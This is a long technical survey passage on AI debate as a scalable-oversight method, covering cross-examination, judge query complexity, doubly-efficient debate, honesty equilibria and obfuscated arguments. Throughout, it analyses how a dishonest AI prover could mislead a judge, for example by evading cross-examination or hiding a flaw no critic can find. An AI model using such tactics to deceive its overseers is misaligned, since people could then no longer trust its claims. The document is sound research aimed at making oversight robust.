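In the prime example, the critic asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, the critic disputes the second part, because that part then contains only one prime, 7. If the copy says yes, the critic disputes the step of adding the two parts. The copy can't pick the safer answer because it doesn't know which part the critic will attack. If different copies give different answers, the critic shows the judge both.

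The prover might refuse to commit, for example by replying that the question makes no sense. But a prover who won't say whether a statement is true can't rely on it later, because the critic can show the judge the refusal. Barnes and colleagues were hopeful about the rule but thought some mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

If the players have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, because the answers from copies of the prover form a fixed table, like those of a prover without memory. Suppose the prover claims that a computation ends in a certain state after 2^n steps. In an ordinary debate, the prover describes the state halfway through, the critic picks the half that contains a mistake, and they keep halving until one step is left. This fails if a state is too long to write down, because the prover can then describe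 the middle state only vaguely and fill in the details to suit whichever half the critic picks.

With cross-examination, the critic can ask a copy of the prover from the start of the debate for any single bit of any state. Together, the copy's answers describe a complete computation. If the claim is false, this computation must contain an error at some step, and the critic steers the debate to that step. If the prover then gives a different value for one of the bits, the critic asks the copy for that bit and shows the judge the contradiction.

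To do this, the critic has to know what the copy would say about exponentially many bits. Barnes and colleagues assume that the two debaters are copies of the same model, so each knows whatever the other knows. This creates a problem, because a dishonest debater wants its copies to agree in ways its opponent can't predict. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical and teammates lose unless they make the same move. They suspected that the game has no equilibrium and that training might be unstable.

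Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team designed two substitutes. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer about an earlier claim can go back to that claim and replay the debate from there, with the opponent's answer fixed. A losing debater could go back repeatedly, so this works only if people play in good faith.

In the second version, each debater has a partner who waits outside. If a debater suspects that the opponent has changed their story, the opponent's partner comes in, reads the debate only up to the claim in question, and gives their own answer. The suspicious debater's partner then sees both answers, and their side wins the debate if they correctly guess which one came from the partner outside. The team had not yet tried this version. A reader of the write-up objected that a debater who expects to lose might as well make this challenge, since a blind guess is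 right half the time.

Researchers have since tested debate with both human and AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), only the human judges benefited reliably.

### Naming one faulty step

If an argument is short enough, the prover can write it out in full at the start instead of leaving the details to copies. The critic then names one faulty step, and the judge looks only at that step. Later papers call this cross-examination too. Either way, the prover must settle every detail before learning which one the critic will attack.

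In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits the judge has to read, including any bits of the original input. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number that suffices. They describe a computation as a circuit of gates that each take two bits and produce one.

As a small example, suppose three people vote 1, 0 and 1, and the prover falsely claims that the majority voted 0. Four gates can work out the majority:

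| Gate | How to calculate it | True value | Prover's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vote 1 and vote 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Vote 1 or vote 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Gate 2 and vote 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (the result) | Gate 1 or gate 3 | 1 | 0 |

The critic names gate 3. The judge reads the prover's value for gate 3 and the two bits that go into it. Both of these are 1, so gate 3 should be 1 as well, and the prover loses. If the prover had written 1 for gate 3, gate 4 would have been wrong instead. The judge has read two bits to learn which gate the critic means and three to check it. (With only three votes, it would have been quicker to count them.)

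If a claim is false, the prover can't make every gate follow from its inputs and end with the result it wants. If the claim is true, an honest prover writes the true values, so the critic has no faulty gate to point to. The judge therefore needs to read at most log₂(circuit size) + 3 bits. Naming one of a million gates takes 20 bits, because 2^20 is just over a million, so the judge reads at most 23 bits. With a billion gates, the judge reads at most 33.

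If the players instead traced a path from the result back to an input, taking turns to choose which way to go, the judge would have to read the whole path. For a circuit with a trillion gates and paths a million gates long, describing the path takes about a million bits, while naming a gate takes at most 43.

If the right answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log n bits. The value of the first bit can send the judge to either of two places, the next bit to any of four, and so on, so a judge who reads 19 bits has at most 524,287 possible places to look. If the input has a million bits, the judge will never read some of them, whatever the players write. Changing one of those bits could change the right answer without changing who can win the debate, so the judge needs to read at least 20 bits.

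For example, whether a million bits include an odd number of 1s depends on every bit. A circuit with 999,999 gates can compute this if each gate outputs whether its two inputs differ. The judge therefore needs to read between 20 and 23 bits. Choosing at random where to look saves very little, because even a judge who may be wrong a third of the time needs at least log n − 3 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits, meaning at most some fixed multiple of log n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. A program can solve these problems with a polynomial amount of memory and a polynomially long hint that depends only on the length of the input.

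To decide one of these problems, the players first hold an ordinary debate of polynomial length. The prover then writes out every step of the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and the critic names a faulty step. The judge checks only that step, without reading the whole debate.

Conversely, a judge who reads at most c·log n bits has at most about n^c places to look. The players can skip the rounds that the judge never reads by imagining what the opponent would have said. The hint can be a table of polynomial length that lists where the judge should look next and what verdict to give. This leaves an ordinary debate of polynomial length, so the problem is in PSPACE/poly.

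For a million-bit input, about 20 queries is the minimum for problems that depend on every bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that about 20 is enough however complex the problem, because their own upper bound is 43 for a circuit with n² gates. However, it may be hard to prove that any familiar problem needs many more than 20. Proving that a problem in NP needs log n + 6 queries would also prove that its circuits need at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound they cite for such problems is about 5n.

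A real judge may have to do more than look up a step. In an example from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an AI judge accepted a faulty program after checking it on the sample inputs and one trivial case. When a critic gave a specific reason why the program was wrong, the judge came up with a new test, traced how the program would handle it, and changed its verdict.

### Players with limited computing power

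A judge who reads 23 bits relies on someone else to evaluate the million gates. For some problems in PSPACE, the only known methods take exponential time, so a critic with a realistic computer might be unable to find the faulty step.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest player to have a polynomial-time strategy that wins even if the dishonest player has unlimited computing power. Unlike in the Ackermann game, a single efficient critic has to beat every prover of a false claim.

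The computation may also consult an oracle that represents human judgment. For example, an AI system that drafts a contract could check each clause by following written instructions, some of which depend on whether a person would find the clause acceptable. During training, the players predict what people would say and only the judge asks actual people, so only the judge's queries take human time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the critic because random questions can't always replace it when there is an oracle.

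Suppose the computation takes T steps and each question to the oracle is l bits long. The prover writes out all the steps, the critic names one, and the judge checks it, asking the oracle if necessary. An honest critic finds a mistake by running the computation and comparing the results with the prover's. At the first difference, everything the step depends on is correct, so the step itself must be wrong.

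The alternative without cross-examination is to halve the computation repeatedly, as in the prime-counting debate. The costs of the two methods, up to constant factors, depend on T, l and the amount of memory S that the computation uses:

| Cost | Repeated halving | Naming a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Honest players' time | T log T | T log T |
| Judge's time | S log T | l log T |
| Judge's questions to the oracle | Constant | Constant |

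Suppose a computation takes a million steps and uses 100,000 bits of memory. With halving, the judge has to check about 20 states of 100,000 bits each. If questions to the oracle are 1,000 bits long, a judge who checks one named step reads only about 1,000 bits and asks the oracle at most one question. The honest players do only slightly more work than running the computation once.

The same protocol works if the prover has to find a solution itself. The prover writes down a solution and an argument for it, and the computation consists of checking that argument.

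When the prover wins against an honest critic, people who checked every step would accept the claim. It may still be false if they get one of the questions wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle makes systematic mistakes, or when the players can't predict it accurately.

### When people give different answers

People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle that answers yes only with a certain probability, which means the computation can turn out differently each time. They assume that it accepts a true claim more than two thirds of the time and a false one less than one third. If the prover could write out a run of the computation itself, it could choose one that happens to accept a false claim. The critic could not point to a faulty step, because every answer in the run would be one that somebody might give.

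The players therefore produce the run together, one bit at a time:

1. The prover states the probability p that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on.
2. Each player asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point.
3. The prover writes 1 if the result is at most p, and otherwise writes 0.
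4. The critic may abort the debate if p looks wrong. The judge then asks the oracle many times and compares the share of yes answers with p. The prover loses if the difference is too large and wins otherwise.
5. If the critic never aborts, the prover wins if the last bit is 1.

For example, 0.83 and 0.41 add up to 1.24, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.24. If p is 0.75, the prover writes 1. If the prover wanted a 0 and had already seen the critic's 0.41, it could answer 0.5 instead, which gives 0.91. A fresh copy has not seen the other number, so the result is random as long as one of the players chooses at random.

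Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, excluding studies with clear flaws. The prover excludes one study and states that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If the critic aborts, human raters judge the study, and the prover wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

The judge can't detect very small errors in p, so a dishonest prover could make one at every step. How much this matters depends on the computation. Suppose it accepts only if the oracle answers yes to all of 1,000 questions. Lowering the probability of each yes from 1 to 0.999 lowers the chance of acceptance from 100% to 37%. If the computation instead asks one of these questions, chosen at random, the chance falls only to 99.9%.

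Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a Lipschitz condition. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the oracle's probabilities by at most δ changes the chance of acceptance by at most Kδ. In the example, K is about 1,000 if the computation accepts only if every answer is yes, but 1 if it asks a single question.

An honest critic estimates each probability by sampling and aborts if the prover's figure is too far off. The errors it misses are very likely smaller than 1/(150K), so together they change the chance of acceptance by at most 1/150. Allowing for sampling errors, an honest prover of a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, while a prover of a false claim wins at most 40% of the time against an honest critic. The majority verdict of 101 separate debates would then be right about 98% of the time.

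The number of questions the judge has to ask grows with K² but does not depend on T. With the constants in the written proof, even K = 1 requires about 20 million questions after an abort, because the judge has to detect errors as small as 1/600. If the computation needs 1,000 yes answers, K² is a million, so the judge would ask fewer questions by going through all 1,000 several times. The protocol saves human work only when K is much smaller than the square root of T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of this theorem with the proof assistant Lean, using different constants and an outside source of random numbers.

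### The cost of writing everything out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' later paper on prover-estimator debate uses a software example to explain what doubly-efficient debate gives up. In a recursive debate about a large change to a program, the critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The prover traces the function step by step. The critic then disputes what a library function does, and the prover cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the system uses a different version of the library, and the judge looks up the version number.

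The prover had to explain only the parts of the program that the critic disputed. In a doubly-efficient debate, the prover would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The judge would still read very little, but the prover would no longer save any work. The prime-counting debate needs only 100 rounds, while a record of testing every number below 2^100 would have more than 10^30 entries.

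Doubly-efficient debate is therefore limited to claims for which the prover can write out a complete argument that people could check. Recursion would remove this limit, but under ordinary recursive rules a dishonest prover can use an obfuscated argument, whose flaw the critic can't feasibly find. Prover-estimator debate brings back recursion and protects against obfuscation, but it drops counterarguments and cross-examination. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem how to restore them without losing that protection.

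## When is honesty an equilibrium, and when is it the only one?

Even players who can find every good argument may not have time to present them all. The judge then has to decide based on only part of the evidence, and the verdict can depend on who speaks first, what each player has to prove, and whether a losing player gains anything by conceding.

### Two reports out of five

Suppose an expert has compared two TV channels and written a report for each weekday. The prover claims that channel A is better on most days, and the critic claims that channel B is. Both players have read all five reports, but the judge has time to read only two.

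In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) looked for the rules that lead to the fewest wrong verdicts in such a debate. In their model, players can cite only reports that favour their own side and can't lie about them. Each report is equally likely to favour either channel, so there are 32 equally likely cases.

If only the prover speaks and any two favourable reports are enough to win, the judge errs in the 10 cases where exactly two reports favour A. Under the best rule for a single speaker, the prover must show two favourable reports from Monday to Wednesday, or favourable reports for both Thursday and Friday. A prover with three favourable reports can always do this. A prover with only two can do it in four of the 10 cases, so the judge makes four errors.

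If both players cite a report at the same time, the judge makes at least five errors on average, because in some cases each player must guess which report the other will cite.

The best rules let the prover cite one report and the critic reply with another. This one leads to only three errors:

| Prover cites | Critic wins by replying with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
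| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

The judge also learns something when the critic can't reply. If the prover cites Friday and the critic can cite neither Monday nor Thursday in reply, all three days must favour A. The prover wins with a false claim if A is better only on Monday and Tuesday, or only on Wednesday and Thursday. The third error is that the prover loses with a true claim if A is better on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because the critic can then answer whatever the prover cites.

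No rule of this kind leads to fewer errors. Ten different sets of three days ought to win, but the prover has only five opening moves. If the critic has two winning replies to a move, it succeeds only with one particular set of three days. If the critic has one winning reply, two good days are enough, so the move succeeds with three of the ten sets but also causes an error. With two moves that have a single winning reply, the prover can win with at most 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 sets, which leaves at least 1 + 2 = 3 errors. With one such move there are at least four errors, and with none at least five. Three or more such moves already cause three errors. (A move with no winning reply causes five by itself.)

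Letting the prover concede a report adds five more opening moves, and Glazer and Rubinstein show that this can remove all the errors. The days form a circle, with Monday after Friday. If the prover cites a day, the critic has to reply with one of the next two days. If the prover concedes a day, the critic has to reply with the day before it or one of the two days after it. A prover with Monday, Wednesday and Friday can now win by conceding Thursday, because the critic would have to reply with Wednesday, Friday or Monday and has only Tuesday and Thursday.

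An even simpler rule also avoids all errors. The prover names three days, and the critic must show that one of them favours B. The judge reads at most one report. The prover commits first and the critic then bears the burden of proof, as in debates where the critic names a faulty step.

### Why a reply's strength depends on what it answers

In the table above, if one player cites Monday and the other Wednesday, the prover wins regardless of which of the two days favours A. If they cite Thursday and Friday, the critic wins either way. So the judge does more than compare the two reports, even though all reports count equally. There are ten pairs of days, and a rule with only three errors allows at most eight winning replies, so every such rule has at least two pairs for which the prover wins either way.

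This may not be bias, because a reply also lets the judge infer something about the reports the critic passed over. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how best to answer a report about Tuesday, 69% preferred citing Wednesday to citing Thursday. A player who skips Wednesday seems to admit that it favours the other side.

People are unlikely to use the table itself because it is hard to remember. If a rule can distinguish only the first three days from the last two, letting the critic reply leads to at least seven errors, while hearing only the prover still leads to four.

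So far the judge has followed a rule fixed in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* also treats the judge as a player who picks the likelier verdict after hearing both reports. Following the table is then an equilibrium, but not the only one. In another, where nobody lies either, the prover cites the first day that favours A, the critic cites the next day that favours B, and the judge infers that any days a player skipped favour the other side. The prover then wins whenever Monday favours A, and the judge makes seven errors in total.

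In the model of *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022), two speakers with opposed interests report publicly in turn, and the first report sets the second speaker's burden of proof. In the efficient equilibrium, both speakers tell the truth and the listener decides as well as if fully informed.

### Revealing one fact at a time

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies longer debates, called feature debates. The debaters know a long list of facts, or features, and the right answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them.

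1. Each debater gives an answer.
2. They take turns revealing features, up to N each. They can't lie about them.
3. The judge calculates the expected answer from the features revealed.
4. Each debater scores by how much closer their answer is to the judge's than the opponent's is.

Suppose the question is whether a program passes all of 20 tests. It does, so the true answer is 1. The judge initially thinks each test is as likely to fail as to pass. If each debater may reveal all 20 results, either can prove alone that the program passes, so the best answer for both is 1.

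If each debater may reveal only 10 test results, a debater who answered 1 reveals 10 passes, while the opponent talks about something else. The judge then puts the chance that the other 10 tests all pass at 1 in 1,024. The best answer for both debaters is therefore 1/1,024. This is the only equilibrium answer, and it is nearly as far as possible from the correct answer, 1.

The judge in this model doesn't consider why the opponent didn't mention a failed test. If a debater who denies that the program passes had to name a failed test, the result of that one test would settle the question.

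That rule doesn't help if the question is whether the number of failed tests is odd, because no single result is evidence for either answer. The judge's estimate stays at 1/2 until all 20 results are known. Even if each debater may reveal 19 results, the opponent won't reveal the last one, so both do best by answering 1/2.

With other starting beliefs, the judge may keep changing sides. Suppose there are ten tests and the judge thinks each has a 1% chance of failing. The judge starts out 9% confident that the number of failures is odd, becomes 92% confident after hearing of one failure, and drops to 7% after a second. The debater who reveals the last failure has a large advantage.

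Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order as a check. If this changes the judge's final estimate by 0.4, for example, the estimate must be wrong by at least 0.2 in one of the two orders. But the check can miss serious errors. In the debate about whether the program passes all 20 tests, the judge's final estimate is 1/1,024 whoever speaks first.

The order also doesn't matter when each argument is independent evidence for or against a claim. Both debaters use their strongest arguments, and there is only one equilibrium answer. That answer can still be wrong if one side has many weak arguments. Suppose the odds start even, one debater has two arguments that each multiply them by 4, and the other has ten that each halve them. If each debater may present only two arguments, the judge reaches odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. All the evidence together gives odds of 1 to 64, or less than 2%.

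Short debates do better when a few features matter much more than the rest. Suppose the first feature can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, and so on. Suppose also that each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. Kovařík and Carey's bound on the error is then 1/32 after 25 rounds and 1/1,024 after 100.

Feature debates leave out claims about many features at once, which an opponent could disprove by pointing to a single error. Kovařík and Carey expect such claims to be critical to the success of debate. They matter a lot for the odd-or-even question, which the judge in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol can settle by checking a single step of the prover's count.

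### Paying players to concede

In a zero-sum debate, a losing player has nothing to gain by conceding. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski proposed a way to change this in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. After each statement, the judge decides whether it seems to refute the one before. If it does, the speaker gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. Conceding carries no penalty, and the debate may also stop at random after any turn.

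In Demski's example, one player advises someone who has found $100 to buy a kitten. The other player objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for colleagues. The first player replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. Both objections convince the judge, so each player has gained 1 point and lost 2. The second player then concedes.

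The penalty for being refuted has to be larger than the reward for convincing the judge. Suppose a player can make a false reply that convinces the judge until the opponent refutes it, and the debate stops with probability 10% after each turn. The player earns 1 point for the reply, and the opponent has a 90% chance of getting to refute it. If a refutation takes away 1 point, lying gains the player 0.1 points on average. With a penalty of 2 points, lying loses them 0.8 on average, so they do better to concede.

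Kovařík had argued in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* that the players' interests must be strictly opposed. Suppose pointing out a fatal flaw would raise a debater's chance of winning by 5%, but with a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point it out if confusion counts as a draw, but not if it counts as a loss for both players. Demski's scores don't punish confusion, but they give players a reason to keep quiet if they expect a convincing reply.

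### Does the argument need questions to decompose?

Many arguments for debate assume factored cognition, the idea that a right answer breaks down into smaller claims that people can check. Demski wanted to assume only that every misleading argument has a refutation that people would accept.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this already implies a breakdown. Suppose B is the best objection to an answer and C is the best reply to B. The answer stands if C does, and one can defend C the same way until a player has no objection left.

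Demski objected that people can't check the last step, that no good objection exists. They would have to trust the players to have found any that did. A right answer may also have no argument in its favour. For example, if Plato ate fish two days before he met Socrates, nobody could establish that now by debating. Shah eventually conceded that Demski's assumption doesn't seem to imply factored cognition.

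Without decomposition, a debate can settle fewer questions. Demski's judge assesses each statement on its merits, so it can check a proposed route for a travelling salesman. But in the debate about the number of primes below 2^100, the judge has to accept the counts for each half of the range unless the critic disputes them. Demski therefore expects debate without decomposition to handle questions in NP, but not necessarily all of PSPACE.

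### Honesty for the first player

Shah also argued that zero-sum debate already makes honesty an equilibrium for the first player. If the right answer does break down into a finite tree of claims, the first player can break down whichever claim the second disputes, as in the prime-counting debate, until they reach one the judge can check. An honest first player then always wins, so no other strategy can do better.

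This requires the second player to dispute the first player's claims. Demski imagines a debate in which the first player derives 2 + 2 = 4 from simpler sums. The second replies that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 is one less. If the debate moves to this new argument, the second player can defend 2 + 3 = 6 by claiming that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on indefinitely. A judge would spot the trick in this example, but might miss it in a harder argument. Shah proposes pursuing both players' arguments, which takes about twice the work.

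Under these conditions, honesty is also the first player's only equilibrium choice. As Kovařík and Carey note, all equilibria of a zero-sum game give a player the same expected score. If an honest first player can always win, any equilibrium strategy for that player must also win against every opponent, which rules out any lie that the second player can refute.

The second player loses to an honest opponent whether they lie or concede, so they have no reason to be honest. Demski's scores would make conceding better for them than lying, but the judge gets the right answer without those scores.

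### When every argument has a reply

Honest players need false replies to run out before the debate ends. If they don't, the players can keep refuting each other, and whoever speaks last wins. Demski's scores don't solve this. Suppose every statement, true or false, has a reply that convinces the judge, and the debate again stops with probability 10% after each turn. Two of the equilibria are:

- Both players refute false statements and concede to true ones.
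- The first player answers every objection, and the second always concedes.

In the first equilibrium, a first player who lies can expect to be refuted and lose 2 points, so they tell the truth. In the second, the first player can lie without penalty. An objection would earn the second player 1 point, but the second player would then lose 2 points 90% of the time when the first player replied. The first player would make that reply because it earns a point and the second player then concedes. In both equilibria, the judge sees the first player give an answer and the second player concede.

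Shah argued that if every statement has a convincing reply, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium. The players can't learn from the game which statements are true, so a strategy that is sometimes dishonest can do as well as an honest one.

Demski agreed and conceded there was little reason to prefer the new scores, but still thinks lies may be harder to find than honest refutations, so players might learn to be honest in training. This would depend on how the training works, because players who knew every possible reply would have no such reason to be honest.

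A stronger guarantee is that honesty is a dominant strategy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves this for both players in a protocol that limits how fragile an argument may be. An honest player then doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the opponent is playing.

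## Why can a critic lose to an argument both sides know is flawed?

An honest critic wins a debate by finding the prover's mistake. An obfuscated argument contains a mistake that neither player can feasibly find, although both can know it exists. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI encountered such arguments in debates between people about physics, and none of the rules they tried could prevent these arguments.

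### How the problem arose

Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further, in which Barnes played both sides. Without friction, the water had to go equally far from both pipes, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle that the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had a higher pressure and would therefore squirt water further. Barnes was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

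Under the team's rules, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. The perpetual motion argument was a good reason to reject the conclusion, but the judge was supposed to settle one small dispute, not weigh two large arguments about physics.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that they seemed able to construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each argument branches into many subclaims, and only a few are false. At the early branches it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and checking every subclaim seems to be the only way to find it.

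The recipe starts with a subclaim that is probably true if the prover's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The prover argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of these two claims in the same way.

For example, suppose F is false and nobody knows whether A is true. The prover defends F by claiming A and "if A then F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. To defend A, the prover picks another uncertain statement B and claims both "if B then A" and "if (if B then A), then A". Both are true if A is true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. The prover defends "if A then F" in the same way with a third statement, C. Now there are four claims, and each is equally likely to be the only false one. After 20 rounds there are more than a million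 claims, and still only one is false.

### A number with no factors anywhere

A prover can do the same with prime numbers, because showing that a large number isn't prime is much easier than finding its factors. If n is an odd prime, 2^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 after division by n. Since 2^90 leaves remainder 64 after division by 91, 91 can't be prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal that its factors are 7 and 13. More reliable tests work quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but no one knows an efficient method for factoring the product of two large random primes.

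Suppose the prover claims that such a product is prime. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how the debate goes:

1. The prover divides the possible factors into q intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor.
2. The critic picks an interval to dispute.
3. The prover divides that interval into q smaller ones and again claims that none contains a factor.
4. They continue until the critic has picked d times, and the judge checks the last interval.

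The prover needs to consider only numbers from 2 up to the square root of the product, and only the smaller of the two primes lies in that range. So exactly one of the first q claims is false. Both players can run the test and know that a claim is false, but a critic who could reliably pick it could factor the number.

If the factor is equally likely to be in any interval, each guess the critic makes is right with probability 1/q. One wrong guess loses the game, because everything the prover says after that is true. The critic therefore finds the flaw with probability 1/q^d. With q = 10 and d = 6, this is one in a million, although the prover has made only 60 claims.

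A computer could easily check a million possible factors, but the factor could have 300 digits. With ten intervals per round, each round settles roughly one digit, so a factor that long takes about 300 rounds, and the critic's chance is about 1 in 10^300.

This also makes it hard to train players by rewarding them for winning. Even with q = 10 and d = 6, the critic would catch the prover in only about one in a million debates on average, and the prover would be rewarded for lying in all the others.

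### Why the theorem survives

Irving and colleagues proved that optimal play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE. The factoring debate is consistent with this theorem, because a critic with unlimited computing power factors the number and picks the right interval every time.

For any particular number, some efficient critic wins because the factor is written into its program. But the players have no feasible way to find this program. As in the Ackermann game, some permitted critic would defeat the false claim, but the prover may never face that critic. A win for the prover shows only that the critic it faced couldn't refute the claim within its computational limits.

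Barnes and Christiano had hoped that an AI system with clever shortcuts, even without unlimited computing power, could guide a judge through an argument far too long to write out. They now think that if the players are limited to polynomial time, one can trust only conclusions in MA. This is the class of claims with polynomial-length proofs that a judge can check in polynomial time using random choices.

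This restriction is serious because people often know things they can't prove to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert may have good reason to be 90% sure of an answer but be unable to write an argument a layperson could check step by step. The expert's concepts make the reasoning much shorter, and the expert may trust those concepts only because of long experience.

### Giving the critic more power

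Suppose the critic may go back and try other intervals. If it follows k different paths to the end, its chance of finding the factor is k/q^d, so 1,000 attempts raise a one-in-a-million chance to one in a thousand. In Coquand's minimum game, going back helped the prover because each of the critic's replies contained a better number. Here the critic learns almost nothing from a failed attempt, because the prover says "no factor here" whether or not there is one.

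Choosing where to look more cleverly may not help either. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a limit for arguments in which every subclaim must hold and the judge can learn the answers to the last questions only by asking for them. Asking m of these questions improves the judge's ability to tell a true claim from a false one by at most m/q^d. The limit holds even if an honest critic helps the judge and both can see the whole argument.

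Arguments with many mistakes can also be hard to refute. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the players can count things exactly in small ranges but only estimate the number in large ones. Suppose the prover's total is 1,000 too high, and the prover spreads the excess evenly over the range. A critic who picks one half at random leaves about half of the excess behind. After ten rounds about one error is left, and after 20 there is probably none. (This assumes that the estimates are otherwise accurate.)

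Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if a critic could find a flaw by choosing steps at random. The argument has to be either fairly small or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong.

Cross-examination doesn't expose the prover, because every copy answers "no factor" for every interval, and these answers are consistent with each other. Together they imply that the number is prime, which is false, but the critic would have to name the factor to show the judge which answer is wrong.

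The critic can know everything the prover knows and still not find the flaw, because the prover doesn't know where it is either. Rewinding a copy of the prover to ask it random questions rarely works, because almost all its answers are true. If only one answer in a million is false, 300 random questions have a 0.03% chance of finding it.

Having to commit to its answers doesn't hinder the prover, because it can answer "no factor" for all the intervals in a single sentence at the start and never has to retract it. The critic can hold the prover to these answers but can't check them. Requiring the prover to write out the full evidence for each answer would solve this, but only for arguments short enough to write out.

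Barnes and Christiano also let a player give up a small part of their score at the end of each round to choose where the debate goes next. If both players want to do this, one is chosen at random, and if neither does, the debate ends. Filan's (2021) podcast interview with Barnes gives the reasoning for this rule. A critic who knows where the mistake is can follow it to the end, win, and recover the points, while someone who attacks a correct argument keeps giving up points and never finds a mistake. In the factoring debate, however, the honest critic gives up points six times and almost always arrives at a true claim, so it loses in the same way as the dishonest player the rule was meant to deter.

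The honest side could instead argue its own case by presenting a test that shows the number isn't prime and a proof that the test works. If the prover replies that this proof also contains a mistake that nobody can find, the judge can check every step, because the proof is short. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't expect factoring itself to cause trouble in a real debate.

In the physics debates, the honest arguments were long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two of them, and each had about 30 subclaims with less than half of the argument complete. On the narrowest questions the players hardly disagreed. At most, one player's probability was about 100% and the other's was 96%. To side with the honest player, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an answer, which is probably too much to ask.

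A judge can't solve the problem by believing any critic who says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic could then defeat every long honest argument by making the same claim. Whether or not the critic is honest, the judge sees a complicated argument whose steps almost always prove correct when someone checks them.

### Spotting an obfuscated argument

A judge can't ban obfuscated arguments because they look like honest ones. They are long, and a single error can make them fail, but this is also true of many honest arguments. They usually differ from the reasoning that led the player to the answer, but honest players also have to depart from their own reasoning when it relies on an intuition that the judge doesn't share.

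A reader of the report suggested holding a separate debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. This would be hard because an expert may find an argument suspicious without being able to explain why. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics one might at least object that arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces. In quantum physics, though, Barnes would have no idea which approaches were reasonable.

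A player who has solved many problems may know from experience that one approach works better, but can't easily defend this in a debate. The player could claim separately that the approach worked well on the first half of the examples and on the second half, and let the opponent dispute either claim. But a model doesn't remember how well each rule of thumb worked on every example it learned from.

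Christiano proposed a method called imitative generalization for knowledge of this kind. Suppose people who know nothing about dog breeds have to label photographs of dogs. A model trained on labelled examples might learn to recognise huskies by the snow in the background, and then fail on a husky standing on grass. Imitative generalization searches for written instructions that people find plausible and that lead them to label the examples correctly. People would reject a rule about snow but accept one about grey fur and pointed ears. They then use the instructions to label new photographs, and a model learns to imitate their labelling.

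In a debate, players could appeal to such instructions without going through all the examples again. But the instructions for everything a large model has learned would be far too long for a person to read. Debate could help people examine them, but they would still need to be in a form that people can understand and that a computer can improve as easily as a neural network. Barnes said in 2021 that the team had no version that seemed likely to work.

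### Questions with a planted answer

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a way to test whether the prover can answer the questions that its argument depends on. The critic picks two large primes, multiplies them, and shows the product to a fresh copy of the prover. It then chooses an interval that contains one of the primes and asks the copy whether the interval contains a factor of the product. If the copy says no, the critic can continue the debate with this question and win, because it knows the factor. Cryptographers call this kind of secret information a trapdoor.

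This works only if the critic can make up questions with a trapdoor and the copy can't tell them from the real ones. If the critic picked its primes in an unusual way, the copy might notice and admit that it doesn't know the answer.

Some questions have no usable trapdoor. Nobody can feasibly find an input to a cryptographic hash function that gives a chosen output. Suppose the question is whether, for a given x, there is a w such that x and w together hash to a particular output. To plant an answer, the critic would have to find such a pair, which the critic can't feasibly do either. If the question is instead whether some w hashes to x, the critic can plant an answer by choosing w first and calculating x from it.

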